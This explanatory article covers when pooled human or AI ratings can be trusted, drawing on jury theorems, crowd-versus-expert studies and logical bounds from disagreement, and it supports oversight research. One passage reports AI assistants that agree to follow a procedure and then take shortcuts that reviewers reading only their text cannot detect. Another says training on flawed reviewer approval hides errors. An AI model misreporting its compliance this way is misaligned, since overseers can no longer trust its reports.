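# How to tell whether anyone in a pool of overseers knows enough to judge

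## Why combining judgments fails when nobody knows the answer

Developers of AI systems often put the same question to several people or AI models and combine the replies by averaging them or counting votes. They do this to rank competing systems, label training data and check work that they would not leave to a single reviewer. Combining replies can help because individual mistakes tend to cancel, so the group often does better than most of its members. But some members need information about the right answer, or nothing useful will remain once the mistakes have cancelled.

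Suppose eleven people must decide which of two AI answers gives the correct sequence of states for an electronic counter. Both answers are fluent, they contradict each other, and none of the eleven has studied digital electronics. Seven vote for the first answer and four for the second. Someone records that the first answer won, and the record looks the same as one left by eleven electrical engineers.

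A little training may not be enough either. Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction*, asked 24 undergraduates who were taking or had recently taken a digital logic course to compare AI answers to ten questions of this kind. On seven questions, no model's answer matched the official solution, yet 68% of the students' judgments on those seven called a wrong answer correct, even though "None of them" was an option. The study is small, and the students knew which model had written each answer, so brand reputation may explain part of the result.

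A *pool* is the group of people or models whose judgments of the same items someone intends to combine. Each member is a *rater*, and an AI rater is also called a *judge*. *Aggregation* means turning several judgments into one. *Ground truth* is the right answer, established by means other than the pool's judgments, such as an official solution or a laboratory measurement. *Competence* is how much better than guessing a rater does on a given kind of question, so a cardiologist can have plenty of it for heart traces and none for counter circuits. In an *uninformed pool*, such as the eleven voters above, no rater has information that bears on the right answer.

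### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when a majority does better than its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern statement of his theorem. It assumes that one of two options is correct, that every voter has the same probability *p*, greater than one half, of being right, and that whether one voter is right is statistically independent of whether the others are. The probability of a correct majority then rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches certainty. The votes behave like tosses of a biased coin. With enough of them, the share that are correct settles near *p*, which is above one half.

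If eleven independent raters are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time, and with 101 such raters it is right about 98% of the time. If each rater is right 50% of the time, so is the majority, no matter how large the pool is. If each is right only 40% of the time, adding raters makes the majority less accurate. It is right about 25% of the time with eleven raters and about 2% of the time with 101, so the organiser would do better to ask only one person.

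Some pools of judges are right less than half the time. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had non-experts choose between a true and a false statement on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Before any help, 41.3% of the choices were right. The researchers deliberately gave about half of the participants a mistaken starting belief, so the figure does not estimate what the public knows. But at that level of accuracy, voting makes the result worse, since a majority of eleven independent raters would be right only about 28% of the time.

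The theorem's conclusion can hold even when voters are not equally good. As *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) recounts, early extensions kept the conclusion for very large groups as long as voters are better than random on average. The assumption that voters judge independently is much harder to relax. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* contains the extreme case, in which all voters receive effectively the same signal. If that signal is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability *p*, however many people vote.

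Secret ballots do not make raters' judgments independent, because raters who never meet can still have read the same misleading source or learned the same wrong rule of thumb. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats such common causes as normal in real votes. They produce *correlated errors*, which means that different raters get the same items wrong more often than they would if their mistakes were independent.

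*On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) shows that, for an arbitrarily chosen sequence of independent voters, the theorem's conclusion almost surely fails unless votes are weighted according to how well each voter reasons. This result is about a mathematical space of possible voters, and actual raters are not arbitrary draws from it. Still, it is a good reason to require evidence that raters clear the one-half bar, rather than assume they do and worry only about correlation.

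### The error of an average

Many evaluations collect scores on a scale instead of votes. Here the relevant result is a decomposition of the average's error, which *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) credits to Ueda and Nakano (1996). If all raters have the same variance and every pair has the same correlation, the expected squared error of the average is

b² + σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

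The bias, *b*, is the distance between the rating the raters would give on average and the true value. σ² is the variance of a single rater's scores around that average, ρ is the correlation between two raters' deviations from it, and *n* is the number of raters.

Only the last piece, σ²(1 − ρ)/n, shrinks as raters join. Take a ten-point scale with a bias of 1 point, a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.3. One rater has an expected squared error of 5. Ten raters bring it down to about 2.5, and an unlimited supply of further raters would only bring it to 2.2. What remains is b², which is 1, and σ²ρ, which is 1.2. (The same ceiling, expressed as an effective number of votes, matters a good deal for panels of AI judges.)

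The two surviving terms have different sources. The bias term comes from errors in one direction, such as general leniency. Asking raters to compare two outputs removes that kind of bias, because equal leniency towards both cancels in the difference. The correlation term comes from errors that raters share but that change from item to item, as when everyone overrates long answers and underrates short ones. Comparison does not remove these errors, and may make them worse by putting the long answer right next to the short one.

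An uninformed pool can produce a very steady average. Raters who cannot judge a technical report may give it something near 7, the score they give most things that look professional. As more of them reply, the average settles near 7 and its standard error shrinks towards zero, whether the report deserves a 2 or a 9. The standard error measures how precisely the organiser has estimated the pool's opinion.

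Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, challenge the usual explanation of why crowds do well, which assumes that individual estimates scatter evenly around the truth. Someone whose guesses centre on the true value already knows it in some sense, so the explanation assumes the knowledge it was supposed to explain. They tested the assumption on almost 10,000 sets of professional economic forecasts. The average beat every individual forecaster in less than 2% of the sets, and it beat most individuals in less than 70%. When they replaced the economists with simulated unbiased forecasters, the average beat most individuals almost every time. Professional economists are fairly well informed, so this gap is more worrying for pools that may be uninformed.

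### Guessing, shared cues and divided knowledge

Raters who cannot tell the right answer on their own may be in one of three different situations, and a check that detects one can miss another.

In the simplest case, the raters guess independently. Any two of them then agree on half of all two-option items, and the majority is right half the time. A single item can still look decisive, because eleven raters flipping coins split 8 to 3 or wider on about 23% of items. Over many items, though, the votes look like noise.

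Things are worse when raters follow a *shared cue*, a feature such as length or fluency that many of them respond to whether or not it relates to the right answer. Suppose the longer answer is correct on exactly half of the items, and each of eleven raters picks the longer answer 80% of the time. Each rater is right 50% of the time, like a coin-flipper, but any two of them agree on 68% of items, and the majority picks the longer answer about 99% of the time. The majority is therefore nearly always right on half of the items and nearly always wrong on the other half, with comfortable margins on both. An organiser who treats agreement as a sign of knowledge will be confident in the majority's answers on both halves.

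Shared cues are easy to find in real preference data. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected over 12,000 votes from members of the public comparing AI systems that search the web. They fitted a model in which a positive coefficient means that a feature is associated with winning votes. Longer answers and answers with more citations did better. The coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported the claim beside them and 0.27 for irrelevant citations, so judging by the votes, users hardly distinguished the two. These are correlations, and some may have a separate cause.

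The pattern changes when the voters know the field. In *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), researchers compared AI answers to questions about scientific literature. They tended to favor answers with supporting citations (coefficient 0.155) and to reject those with irrelevant or contradicting ones (−0.154). Length still helped, but less than half as much as in the public votes, which suggests that expertise can weaken a cue without eliminating it.

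AI judges also respond to cues. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) ran four AI judges on 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons. A one-standard-deviation advantage in the diversity of cited sources raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points among the human voters and by 5.2 to 7.5 points among the AI judges. The humans could open the cited sources, while the AI judges saw only the citations.

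Combining judgments can also fail when knowledge is divided, so that each rater holds a piece of what the question requires but none holds enough to answer it. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) deals with tasks that cross several fields, where a specialist can say only that a particular option is wrong. Suppose a question has four options, and three specialists can each rule out a different wrong one. If the organiser makes each of them vote for a single answer, each guesses among three remaining options and is right a third of the time. The most popular answer, with ties broken at random, is right about 37% of the time. If the organiser instead asks which options they can exclude, only the correct one remains. A test that scores each specialist's final answers would also make all three look close to useless.

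Information can be missing for two reasons, which call for different remedies. One is that raters lack the skill to judge. Lay participants in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) rated inaccurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers, although everything they needed to see was on the page. When Zhao and colleagues reviewed 150 community votes, they could not assess 17 because the content was unfamiliar.

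At other times nobody showed the raters the evidence. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) gives an example in which three raters with AI assistance all preferred a different reply from the one the original participant had chosen. According to the AI assistance, the chosen reply's closing questions about a movie seemed out of place "without prior context", but there was an earlier conversation that the raters never saw. Their disagreement with the participant therefore cannot count as a mistake in reasoning. Hiring cleverer raters would not have settled the matter, but showing the raters that conversation might have.

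### Which raters are best, and whether any is good enough

Much of the work on aggregation compares raters within a pool to decide which deserve the most weight. Some rater always ranks highest, but a ranking can't show whether even that rater knows enough to judge.

In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 123 undergraduates answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, which the researchers had picked partly for being hard. Mean accuracy was 49%, and individuals ranged from 30% to 67%. A pure guesser's score on 30 such questions has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, and the best of 123 guessers would typically score above 70%. The top score of 67% is therefore no evidence of competence, and giving that person's judgments extra weight would reward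 luck.

The errors were also not simply random. In an earlier trial of the same questions with 90 other students, accuracy on single questions ranged from 19% to 88%. On the question with 19% accuracy, far below the 50% expected from coin-flipping, most students were drawn to the same wrong answer. A majority vote among a larger sample of them would have been even more likely to choose it. Ranking raters by how often they side with the majority can do harm in such a case, because it puts those who most consistently follow the shared cue first.

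What counts as "good enough" also depends on how many raters there are and how independent they are. To get a correct majority 95% of the time, an organiser needs about 65 independent raters who are each right 60% of the time, or close to 7,000 who are each right 51% of the time. If the raters' errors are strongly correlated, it may be impossible to reach 95% with any number of raters.

This matters for AI because comparisons between pairs of outputs are used both to train language models and to evaluate them, as Hou and colleagues note. If the raters in both places favour length, training will produce longer answers and the evaluation will show an improvement even though accuracy has not changed. Reweighting the raters cannot help if none of them can tell which answer is more accurate. The useful options are then to find people with the training, show the raters more evidence, or leave the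 item without a label.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in AI safety research, which developers hope to hand over increasingly to AI systems. It argues that some tasks in this research have no clear standard of success and that human judgment on them is systematically flawed, so reviewers' approval does not show that the work is correct. Training on that approval also concentrates the remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch, and because reviewers share biases, a second reviewer is apt to miss what the first one missed. The paper does not measure this effect, and how far its argument applies depends on how much safety research consists of such tasks. The problem can arise without any ill will on the part of the AI if reviewers approve work they cannot assess.

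Raters are also unlikely to discover the problem on their own. When Jones and colleagues withheld the correct answers, an AI adviser that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, and one that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time. People learned to trust the better adviser only when they were told the correct answer after each question. Usually nobody can give that feedback on the questions for which developers most need a pool of raters.

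## How crowds fail on specialist questions

Researchers can study how a poorly informed pool judges by giving it questions that the researchers can answer by other means. Many have used a *crowd*, a pool drawn from the general public, usually through a website that pays small sums for short tasks. The ratings usually follow a pattern, even when they are wrong. In one experiment, several groups of raters each settled on a different set of wrong answers. In another, the whole crowd agreed on ratings that were almost unrelated to the experts' judgments.

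### Eight brackets and 181 raters

Burnap, Ren and colleagues (2015), in *When Crowdsourcing Fails*, asked 181 online workers to judge the strength of eight load-bearing brackets. The brackets had different shapes but the same amount of material, and the researchers used engineering software to compute how far each would bend under the same load. Each worker looked at all eight together for at least 20 seconds, then rated them one by one from 1 (very weak) to 5 (very strong). The researchers converted the computed strengths to the same scale and used them as the correct answers. They also stretched each worker's ratings to run from 1 to 5, so that nobody counted as wrong just for being harsh or generous.

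The average of all the workers' ratings had a mean squared error of 1.001, or a typical miss of about one point on a five-point scale. The researchers then used a statistical model to try to identify the experts from the ratings alone and give their ratings more weight. This raised the error to 1.728.

The model treats consistency as a sign of expertise, on the assumption that people who know less will rate more erratically. To test that assumption, the researchers grouped workers whose eight ratings were alike, and found five clusters. One had an error of only 0.544, and the researchers took its members to be the experts. The other four had errors of 1.415, 1.652, 2.203 and 6.031. Their members were wrong but also consistent, so the model could not distinguish them from the experts.

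Ignorance alone is unlikely to explain the largest of these errors. A bracket's true score is at most two points from the middle of the scale, so someone who answered 3 every time could not have an error above 4. The workers in the worst cluster probably shared a nearly backwards idea of what makes a bracket strong.

The members of the best cluster may not be experts. The researchers chose it by comparing its ratings with the computed answers, not by asking about its members' training, and one of the five clusters would have come out best even if none contained experts. An organiser without the computed answers would have seen five groups of like-minded people and had no reason to prefer that one.

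Removing the four wrong clusters did not help either. The error of the average rose from 1.001 to 1.228, because those clusters' mistakes had been cancelling some of the other workers' mistakes. Removing only the expert cluster raised the error much less, to 1.060. Whatever accuracy the crowd had therefore came more from mistakes that happened to offset one another than from the people with good answers. With a different mix of workers, the mistakes might not have offset one another as well.

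Burnap and colleagues also simulated crowds of 60 raters, which let them set how much each rater knew. In the first set of simulations, everyone in a crowd had about the same expertise. When expertise was high, plain averaging and the weighted model both came close to the true scores. When it was low, neither did. At levels in between, weighting helped only a little. In the second set, most raters knew little, and the researchers varied the number of experts among them. With too few experts, the model again did not help, but past a certain number it identified them and its error fell almost to zero. The same sudden change occurred when the researchers added simulated raters who answered perfectly to the real crowd of 181 workers. Ten were enough for the model to identify them.

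In another simulation, one group rated every design correctly, while everyone in the other group made the same mistake on one design. The model's output agreed with one group or the other depending on how large and how tightly bunched each group was, regardless of which was right.

### A crowd that agreed with itself

The bracket workers disagreed with one another, which might have made an organiser suspicious, but a well-known set of ratings of AI summaries lacks that warning sign.

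Fabbri and colleagues released the SummEval dataset in 2021. It contains 1,600 summaries from 16 systems, which each summarised the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers scored every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Fabbri and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two groups' average scores, and they relied on the experts from then on.

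Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, reanalyzed the data to see what the crowd had been measuring. A single crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The crowd's average correlated with the experts' average at between 0.006 and 0.072, depending on the criterion. The crowdworkers largely agreed with each other, but they were responding to something different than the experts were.

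The usual statistics do not reveal this problem. *Reliability* is the consistency of raters with one another. For the average of *k* raters, researchers commonly estimate it with the Spearman–Brown formula:

R_k = k R₁ / (1 + (k − 1) R₁)

Here R₁ is the correlation between two single raters. For coherence it was 0.49 among crowdworkers, which gives their five-person average a reliability of 0.83. The three experts' average had a reliability of 0.79. By this measure, the crowd's average would have looked slightly better to an organiser, but only because the crowd had more members. In the first round of the original study, the crowdworkers even agreed with one another more than the experts did. The experts agreed more than the crowdworkers only in a second round, after seeing each other's scores.

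Reliability matters because noise in ratings lowers correlations. Statisticians can correct for that, but the correction assumes that noise is the problem. It raises the correlation between the two groups on coherence only from 0.040 to about 0.05.

The crowd's ratings may have lacked *validity*, which means that ratings measure what the organiser wants to know. Even complete agreement among raters can't establish validity, because raters also agree when they follow a shared cue.

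Narayanan found the problem with a different statistic, η² (eta squared), which is the share of the variation in ratings that goes with membership of some group. SummEval exists to compare summarisation systems, so the groups that matter are the 16 systems:

η² = Σ n_s (m_s − m)² / Σ (x_i − m)²

The numerator adds up the squared distance of each system's mean rating *m_s* from the overall mean *m*, weighted by the system's number of summaries *n_s*. The denominator adds up the squared distance of each rating *x_i* from the overall mean. η² is 0 if every system has the same mean and 1 if the system alone determines the rating. Chance differences push it slightly above zero even for meaningless ratings, so Narayanan shuffled the data 2,000 times to estimate this effect. For 16 systems and 1,600 summaries, chance produced an η² of about 0.009.

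| Ranges across the four criteria | Three experts | Five crowdworkers | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of one rater with the rest of the group | 0.60 to 0.93 | 0.61 to 0.63 | 0 |
| Reliability of the group's average | 0.71 to 0.96 | 0.82 to 0.83 | 0 |
| Variation by system (η²) | 0.18 to 0.34 | 0.006 to 0.012 | 0.009 |
| Variation by article (η²) | 0.05 to 0.23 | 0.11 to 0.16 | 0.062 |

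The crowd's ratings did not detectably depend on which system had written a summary. A ranking of the 16 systems based on these ratings would therefore have been noise, even though the reliability figures were excellent. The ratings varied somewhat with the article, so the crowdworkers were partly reacting to something that all 16 summaries of an article had in common.

Most of what the crowdworkers agreed on remains unexplained. Length does not explain it, since their ratings hardly correlated with length. Nor were they repeating one overall impression across all four ratings, because their overall scores did not match the experts' either. A clerical mistake would produce a similar pattern. If someone had attached the crowd's scores to the wrong summaries of the right articles, the workers would still agree with one another and their scores would still vary by article, but nearly all relation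 to the systems or the experts would disappear. This is only a possibility, but Narayanan's main checks on the data, which reproduce published figures for agreement within each group, could not rule it out.

The crowdworkers were screened native English speakers paid about $12 an hour. They differed from the experts in procedure as well as training, because only the experts had a second round in which they could see each other's scores. Narayanan concludes only that the two groups' ratings are not interchangeable, since the analysis does not prove that the experts were right and the crowdworkers wrong.

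A very low η² can disqualify a pool for a particular comparison, but a high one does not show that the pool is competent. Length had an η² of 0.339 across the 16 systems, about as high as the experts' best figure, so a rater who only counted words would have passed. The check also needs outputs from several systems and ratings that have not been merged into a single score. Of the 13 collections Narayanan examined that researchers use to test AI judges, only SummEval had kept enough detail to compare two groups of raters summary by summary.

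The choice of raters can change what a developer concludes about an AI judge. Narayanan tested six sizes of the same model on the summaries. The average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest to 0.55 for the largest, while the correlation with the crowd never got above 0.06. A developer who had only the crowd's ratings would have concluded that the larger models were no better at judging summaries.

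Another analysis, *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), used the same four criteria and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 is chance agreement and negative values are worse than chance. On consistency, the crowd's median score had an alpha of −0.35 with the experts, against 0.65 for one of the AI judges. Alpha also falls when one group simply gives lower scores than the other, so the crowd did not necessarily rank the summaries in reverse order. On fluency, both the crowd and the AI judges disagreed with the experts.

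### Translation and graduate-level science

There was a similar case before SummEval. In 2021, Freitag and colleagues had professional translators rate the output of machine translation systems that crowdworkers had already scored for an annual competition. According to Narayanan, the professionals' ratings put the systems in a substantially different order, and some automatic measures matched the professionals more closely than the crowd did. The professionals marked individual errors while the crowd gave overall scores, so here too the method may account for part of the difference. Still, who did the rating mattered a great deal for anyone using the competition to choose a system.

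Two years later, Rein and colleagues tested whether clever people could make up for missing expertise by looking things up. Their test, GPQA, has four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote so that the answers would be hard to find by searching the web. People who had a doctorate in the right field, or were working towards one, answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields could use the web freely and spent an average of more than half an hour on each question, but they answered 34% correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

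An average score of 34% does not show how much a vote would help. The non-experts would average 34% if they all knew the same 12% of the answers and guessed the rest. A majority vote would then also be right about 34% of the time, because voting would not improve on their guesses. They could also average 34% if, on every question, each of them were slightly more likely to choose the right answer than any wrong one. If their mistakes were also independent, a large enough group would get nearly everything right by voting, as in Condorcet's theorem.

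GPQA uses questions meant to be answerable only by specialists, so the gap between specialists and outsiders is larger than it would be on ordinary science questions. AI models have since overtaken the human experts on the test, but it is still useful to know that half an hour and a search engine did not turn able outsiders into competent raters.

### Lay raters and clinicians on the same AI answers

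More recent studies have asked lay raters and people with clinical training to judge the same AI outputs. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), three AI models each answered 30 medical questions that members of the public had posted online. Five physicians saw clear differences between the models, but ten lay raters rated all three favourably, with little difference between them.

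The physicians and the lay raters had different tasks, so this result doesn't necessarily repeat SummEval's. The physicians scored qualities such as accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while the lay raters scored how trustworthy the answers seemed and how easy they were to understand and act on. The three models may well have been equally easy to understand, in which case the lay raters were right to score them alike. Only the trust scores suggest that the lay raters missed something, and ten people is a small sample. For one model, the answers that physicians found more accurate and complete were harder for lay raters to follow. A pool that scores medical answers for clarity could therefore favour the less complete ones.

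*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison by giving two annotators from a university counselling programme and 94 American adults versions of the same scoring guide. Both groups judged AI replies to people who had written online about something that distressed them. The annotators coded 60 replies, and the adults rated a larger set that included those 60, with about three people rating each reply. One behaviour studied was endorsement, in which the AI agrees with the writer's account of who did what and who was to blame. Endorsement can sound supportive while hardening a one-sided view.

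The majority of lay raters spotted 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement on which both experts agreed, or 60%. When the experts agreed that endorsement was absent, lay majorities still reported it 14% of the time. The 46-point difference is a rough measure of how well the lay raters told presence from absence. They caught soothing 86% of the time and wrongly reported it 41% of the time, a difference of 45 points. So they seem to have recognised endorsement about as well as soothing but been more reluctant to report it, which is a milder problem than the blind spot Chi and colleagues describe. An organiser could correct for this reluctance, at least in part, if experts had coded some of the replies.

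The overall ratings were less informative. Chi and colleagues had told the AI to reply as a friend, as a therapist or with no special role, and the friendly version endorsed more and challenged less. Lay raters gave the three versions 2.87, 2.78 and 2.73 out of 4 for helpfulness. They could partly detect endorsement when asked about it directly, but this didn't show in their helpfulness ratings. Unlike the crowd in SummEval, this one would also have failed a reliability check, because agreement between individual lay raters on endorsement was only 0.08, where 1 is perfect.

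Experts also disagree with each other, so their ratings are not ground truth. The two counselling annotators agreed only moderately on endorsement, with a kappa of 0.40 (kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement). *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases in a large medical test for AI, and most cases had only about two physicians. When a crowd's rating differs from one expert's, part of the difference may therefore come from the expert.

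### Where crowds come close to experts

Burnap and colleagues point out that crowdsourcing became known for its success on tasks such as saying whether a picture contains a duck, where most people can see the answer and a majority vote mainly removes careless mistakes. Whether a crowd can match experts on harder material depends partly on which aspect of the material it is judging.

*HybridEval* (Mesbah, Arous and colleagues, 2023) collected ratings of 281 ideas from public competitions on dementia care, community finance and renewable energy. Two designers rated every idea, and two or three online workers rated each one. The workers' simple average was closer to the designers' ratings on feasibility than the predictions of machine-learning models trained partly on those ratings, but it was further off on desirability and long-term viability.

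The raters' written reasons are more informative than their scores. Workers and designers often noticed the same thing about an idea and drew opposite conclusions. A designer marked down a plan for car-charging stations because it "already exists in Europe", while workers called it a "convenient solution". Both sides had the same facts but disagreed about whether novelty should count, and the two designers sometimes disagreed with each other about that too. An organiser who treats every such gap as lay ignorance will look for better-informed raters when they actually need to decide what the rating is for.

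Clearer instructions can do some of that work. In an experiment in *Almost an Expert* (Yuan, Luther and colleagues, 2016), 36 online workers criticised weather dashboards by 15 design students. Twelve workers had a design degree and professional experience, and the researchers counted the other 24 as novices. Some workers, chosen at random, wrote freely. The others picked a principle from a *rubric*, here a list of design principles from the course's instructors, before adding their own comments. The students then scored each comment for helpfulness from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written it or how.

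The rubric closed most of the gap between novices and experts who didn't use it. After adjustment for the students' grades and the workers' vocabulary, novices averaged 5.76 without the rubric and 6.69 with it. Experts averaged 6.79 without it and 7.00 with it.

The experiment was too small to show that the gap had disappeared. The margin of error on the difference between unaided experts and novices with a rubric runs from about one point in the novices' favour to 1.3 points in the experts' favour, a range that includes the original gap. The two groups also differed in recruitment and pay. Nearly all the experts came from a site for skilled freelancers and earned $30 for eight designs, while nearly all the novices came from a general crowdsourcing site and earned $3 for four.

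More basically, it is unclear where the improvement came from. When a worker picked a principle, its full description appeared in the comment that the student read. The students were therefore rating the instructors' words along with the novice's, and the instructors' words closely matched the scheme they would use to grade the students. Among the comments that students rated highest, about half of those by unaided experts gave a strong reason for the advice, compared with a fifth of those by novices with the rubric. Yuan and colleagues also note that they measured how helpful the comments seemed, not whether the designs got better.

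Even on that measure, the good result may not hold in other settings. In *Hardhats and Bungaloos*, 106 students in a design-oriented class judged feedback from an online crowd to be worse in several respects than feedback from their classmates, though they also saw some advantages in it.

### What separates the successes from the failures

Some crowds fail because their members are not trying. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a study of crowd fact-checking, traced almost all the errors in one batch of work to people who answered at random. In other batches, the non-random errors seemed to depend on the particular statement, as one would expect if something about it misled people. An organiser can screen out people who answer at random or dilute their answers by averaging, but screening for effort does not help when a statement misleads conscientious raters.

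A bias that people share can persist even when combining their judgments reduces errors. In the experiments in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), group verdicts mostly had fewer misses and false alarms than individual ones. But people miss more targets when targets are rare, and the groups did too.

In other cases, raters don't see the evidence they need. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) examines AI assistants that agree to follow a procedure, such as opening each file separately, and then take a shortcut. Nine people who read only the assistant's text agreed little better than chance about whether it had complied, and they correctly identified none of the 15 sessions in which it had complied. They could have determined this from a log of the assistant's actions.

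The clearest evidence about competence again comes from the brackets. Ulu (2018), in *Computational Design and Evaluation Methods for Empowering Non-Experts in Digital Fabrication*, gave the eight designs to 15 graduate students of mechanical engineering and compared their ratings with those of the original online workers. The students were not specialists in structures, and many of them made large errors individually, but their average was off by about 20% of the length of the scale, compared with 34% for the far larger crowd. The original researchers' figure for the crowd works out at 25%, perhaps because they stretched each worker's ratings first, so the students' advantage may be smaller. On three questions about 3D printing, their advantage was wider, with errors of 11% to 20% compared with 40% to 44% for online workers.

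The students did less well on 114 rough concepts for new products, such as a device for shelling peanuts without electricity. The right answers couldn't be calculated, so Ulu compared the students' ratings with earlier ratings by two trained experts. The students' simple average differed from the experts' ratings by 24%, not far from their result on the brackets, and some of that difference may reflect the experts' own judgment.

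The effect of trying to find the best raters changed most between these tasks. Ulu used a statistical model similar to the one that had failed on the bracket workers. With the engineering students, the model reduced the error on the brackets from 20% to 17%. It raised the error from 34% to 39% with the online workers, and from 24% to 33% with the students on the product concepts. The model helped when the raters had enough relevant training for their consistency to indicate accuracy. An organiser without computed answers to compare the ratings with does not know in advance whether the model will reduce the error or raise it.

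## What the votes alone can prove

The statistical model that failed on the bracket workers relied on the assumption that people who know less rate more erratically. An organiser can avoid all assumptions about how people err and use only what follows logically from a table of which rater gave which answer to which item. This yields only an upper limit on how good the raters can be.

### Counting errors from disagreements

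When two raters give different answers to a yes/no question, one of them is wrong. If they disagree on *d* of *n* items, they have made at least *d* errors between them. A rater who is right on at least a share *a* of the items makes at most (1 − *a*)*n* errors, so both raters can reach that standard only if

d ≤ 2(1 − a)n

The bound comes from an exact relation, which *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Blum and Mitchell) states in terms of agreement. Two raters disagree at a rate of e₁ + e₂ − 2e₁₂, where e₁ and e₂ are their error rates and e₁₂ is the share of items that both get wrong. Nobody can read e₁₂ from the table, because items that both raters get wrong look the same there as items that both get right.

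Suppose three raters each answer 100 yes/no items, every pair disagrees on 46 of them, and the organiser requires 80% accuracy. Two raters who both meet that requirement make at most 20 errors each, so they can disagree on at most 40 items. Every pair exceeds this limit, so at most one of the three raters meets the requirement.

The table also limits how accurate the three raters can be as a group. When three people split on a yes/no item, one disagrees with the other two, which adds two disagreements to the total. The total here is 138, so the raters split on 69 items and were unanimous on 31. Each split item contains at least one error, so the raters made an average of at least 23 errors each, and their average accuracy is at most 77%. In the same way, at least four of the eleven people who voted 7 to 4 on the counter question were wrong, whichever answer was correct.

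The bound also holds for questions with more than two options, where both raters may be wrong when they disagree. On a numeric scale, if one rater gives a report 3 and another gives it 8, their errors add up to at least 5 points. These bounds assume that each item has one right answer. If two designers disagree because one values novelty and the other doesn't, neither is necessarily wrong.

The check catches less when the required accuracy is lower. Two raters who flip coins on 100 items disagree on about 50 of them, and they exceed the limit of 40 about 97% of the time. But the limit rises to 50 if the required accuracy is 75%, and to 80 if it is 60%, which coin-flippers almost never reach. Majority voting is most useful for combining raters of modest accuracy, and at that standard the bound cannot distinguish them from people who are guessing.

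Raters who follow a shared cue pass even the stricter test. In the earlier example, the raters who picked the longer answer 80% of the time were each right on half the items, yet any two of them disagreed on 32%. Two independent raters who were each 80% accurate would also disagree on 32%.

Jiang and Baek (2022), in *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement*, discuss the same gap for two copies of a neural network trained on the same data from different random seeds. The copies could disagree on anything from none of the items to twice their error rate, but in practice their disagreement was very close to the error rate. This result does not follow from the votes alone, so an organiser would need some right answers to check whether it holds for a new pool.

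### Why votes cannot show that nobody knows

Votes alone can never prove that a pool is uninformed. However the raters vote, any one rater's answers could be the correct answer key, which would give that rater a perfect score. This holds as long as nothing besides the votes rules that key out. In the example, the disagreement bound cut the number of raters who might be 80% accurate from three to one, but no table of votes could have cut it to zero.

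Five different keys for those 100 items show how little the table settles:

| Possible answer key | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's answers | 100% | 54% | 54% |
| The majority's answers | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| The majority's answers on 15 unanimous items and on 12 of the 23 items where each rater is outvoted, the opposite elsewhere | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The opposite of the majority's answers | 23% | 23% | 23% |
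| The opposite of A's answers | 0% | 46% | 46% |

Agreement does not prove accuracy either. If all three raters had given the same 100 answers, they might all have been right every time or wrong every time. More generally, reversing every entry in a yes/no answer key changes each rater's accuracy from *p* to 1 − *p* without changing the votes.

Disagreement among raters can sometimes guarantee that one of them scored well. If four raters answer two yes/no questions and give all four possible combinations, one of them has both right. But this is true even if none of them knows anything, and the organiser can't tell which rater it was.

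### No-knowledge alarms

*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns this kind of reasoning into a general procedure called a *no-knowledge alarm*. The organiser first sets a standard, for instance that every judge must be right on more than half of the items that truly have each label. The procedure then lists every possible combination of label counts in the answer key. With 25 items and three labels, there are 351 combinations. For each one, the procedure uses how often each judge chose each label to work out how many correct answers that judge could have given. If no combination would let all the judges meet the standard, the alarm goes off, because at least one judge must be falling short of it.

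*Logical Alarms for Misaligned Classifiers*, part of the documentation for Corrada-Emmanuel's NTQR software, gives a ten-item example that can be checked by hand. One judge answers "a" twice and "b" eight times, and the other does the reverse. If the first judge correctly identified more than half of the true a's with only two "a" answers, there can be at most three true a's. Likewise, if the second judge correctly identified more than half of the true b's, there can be at most three true b's. That accounts for at most six of the ten items, so the alarm goes off because the judges can't both have met that standard.

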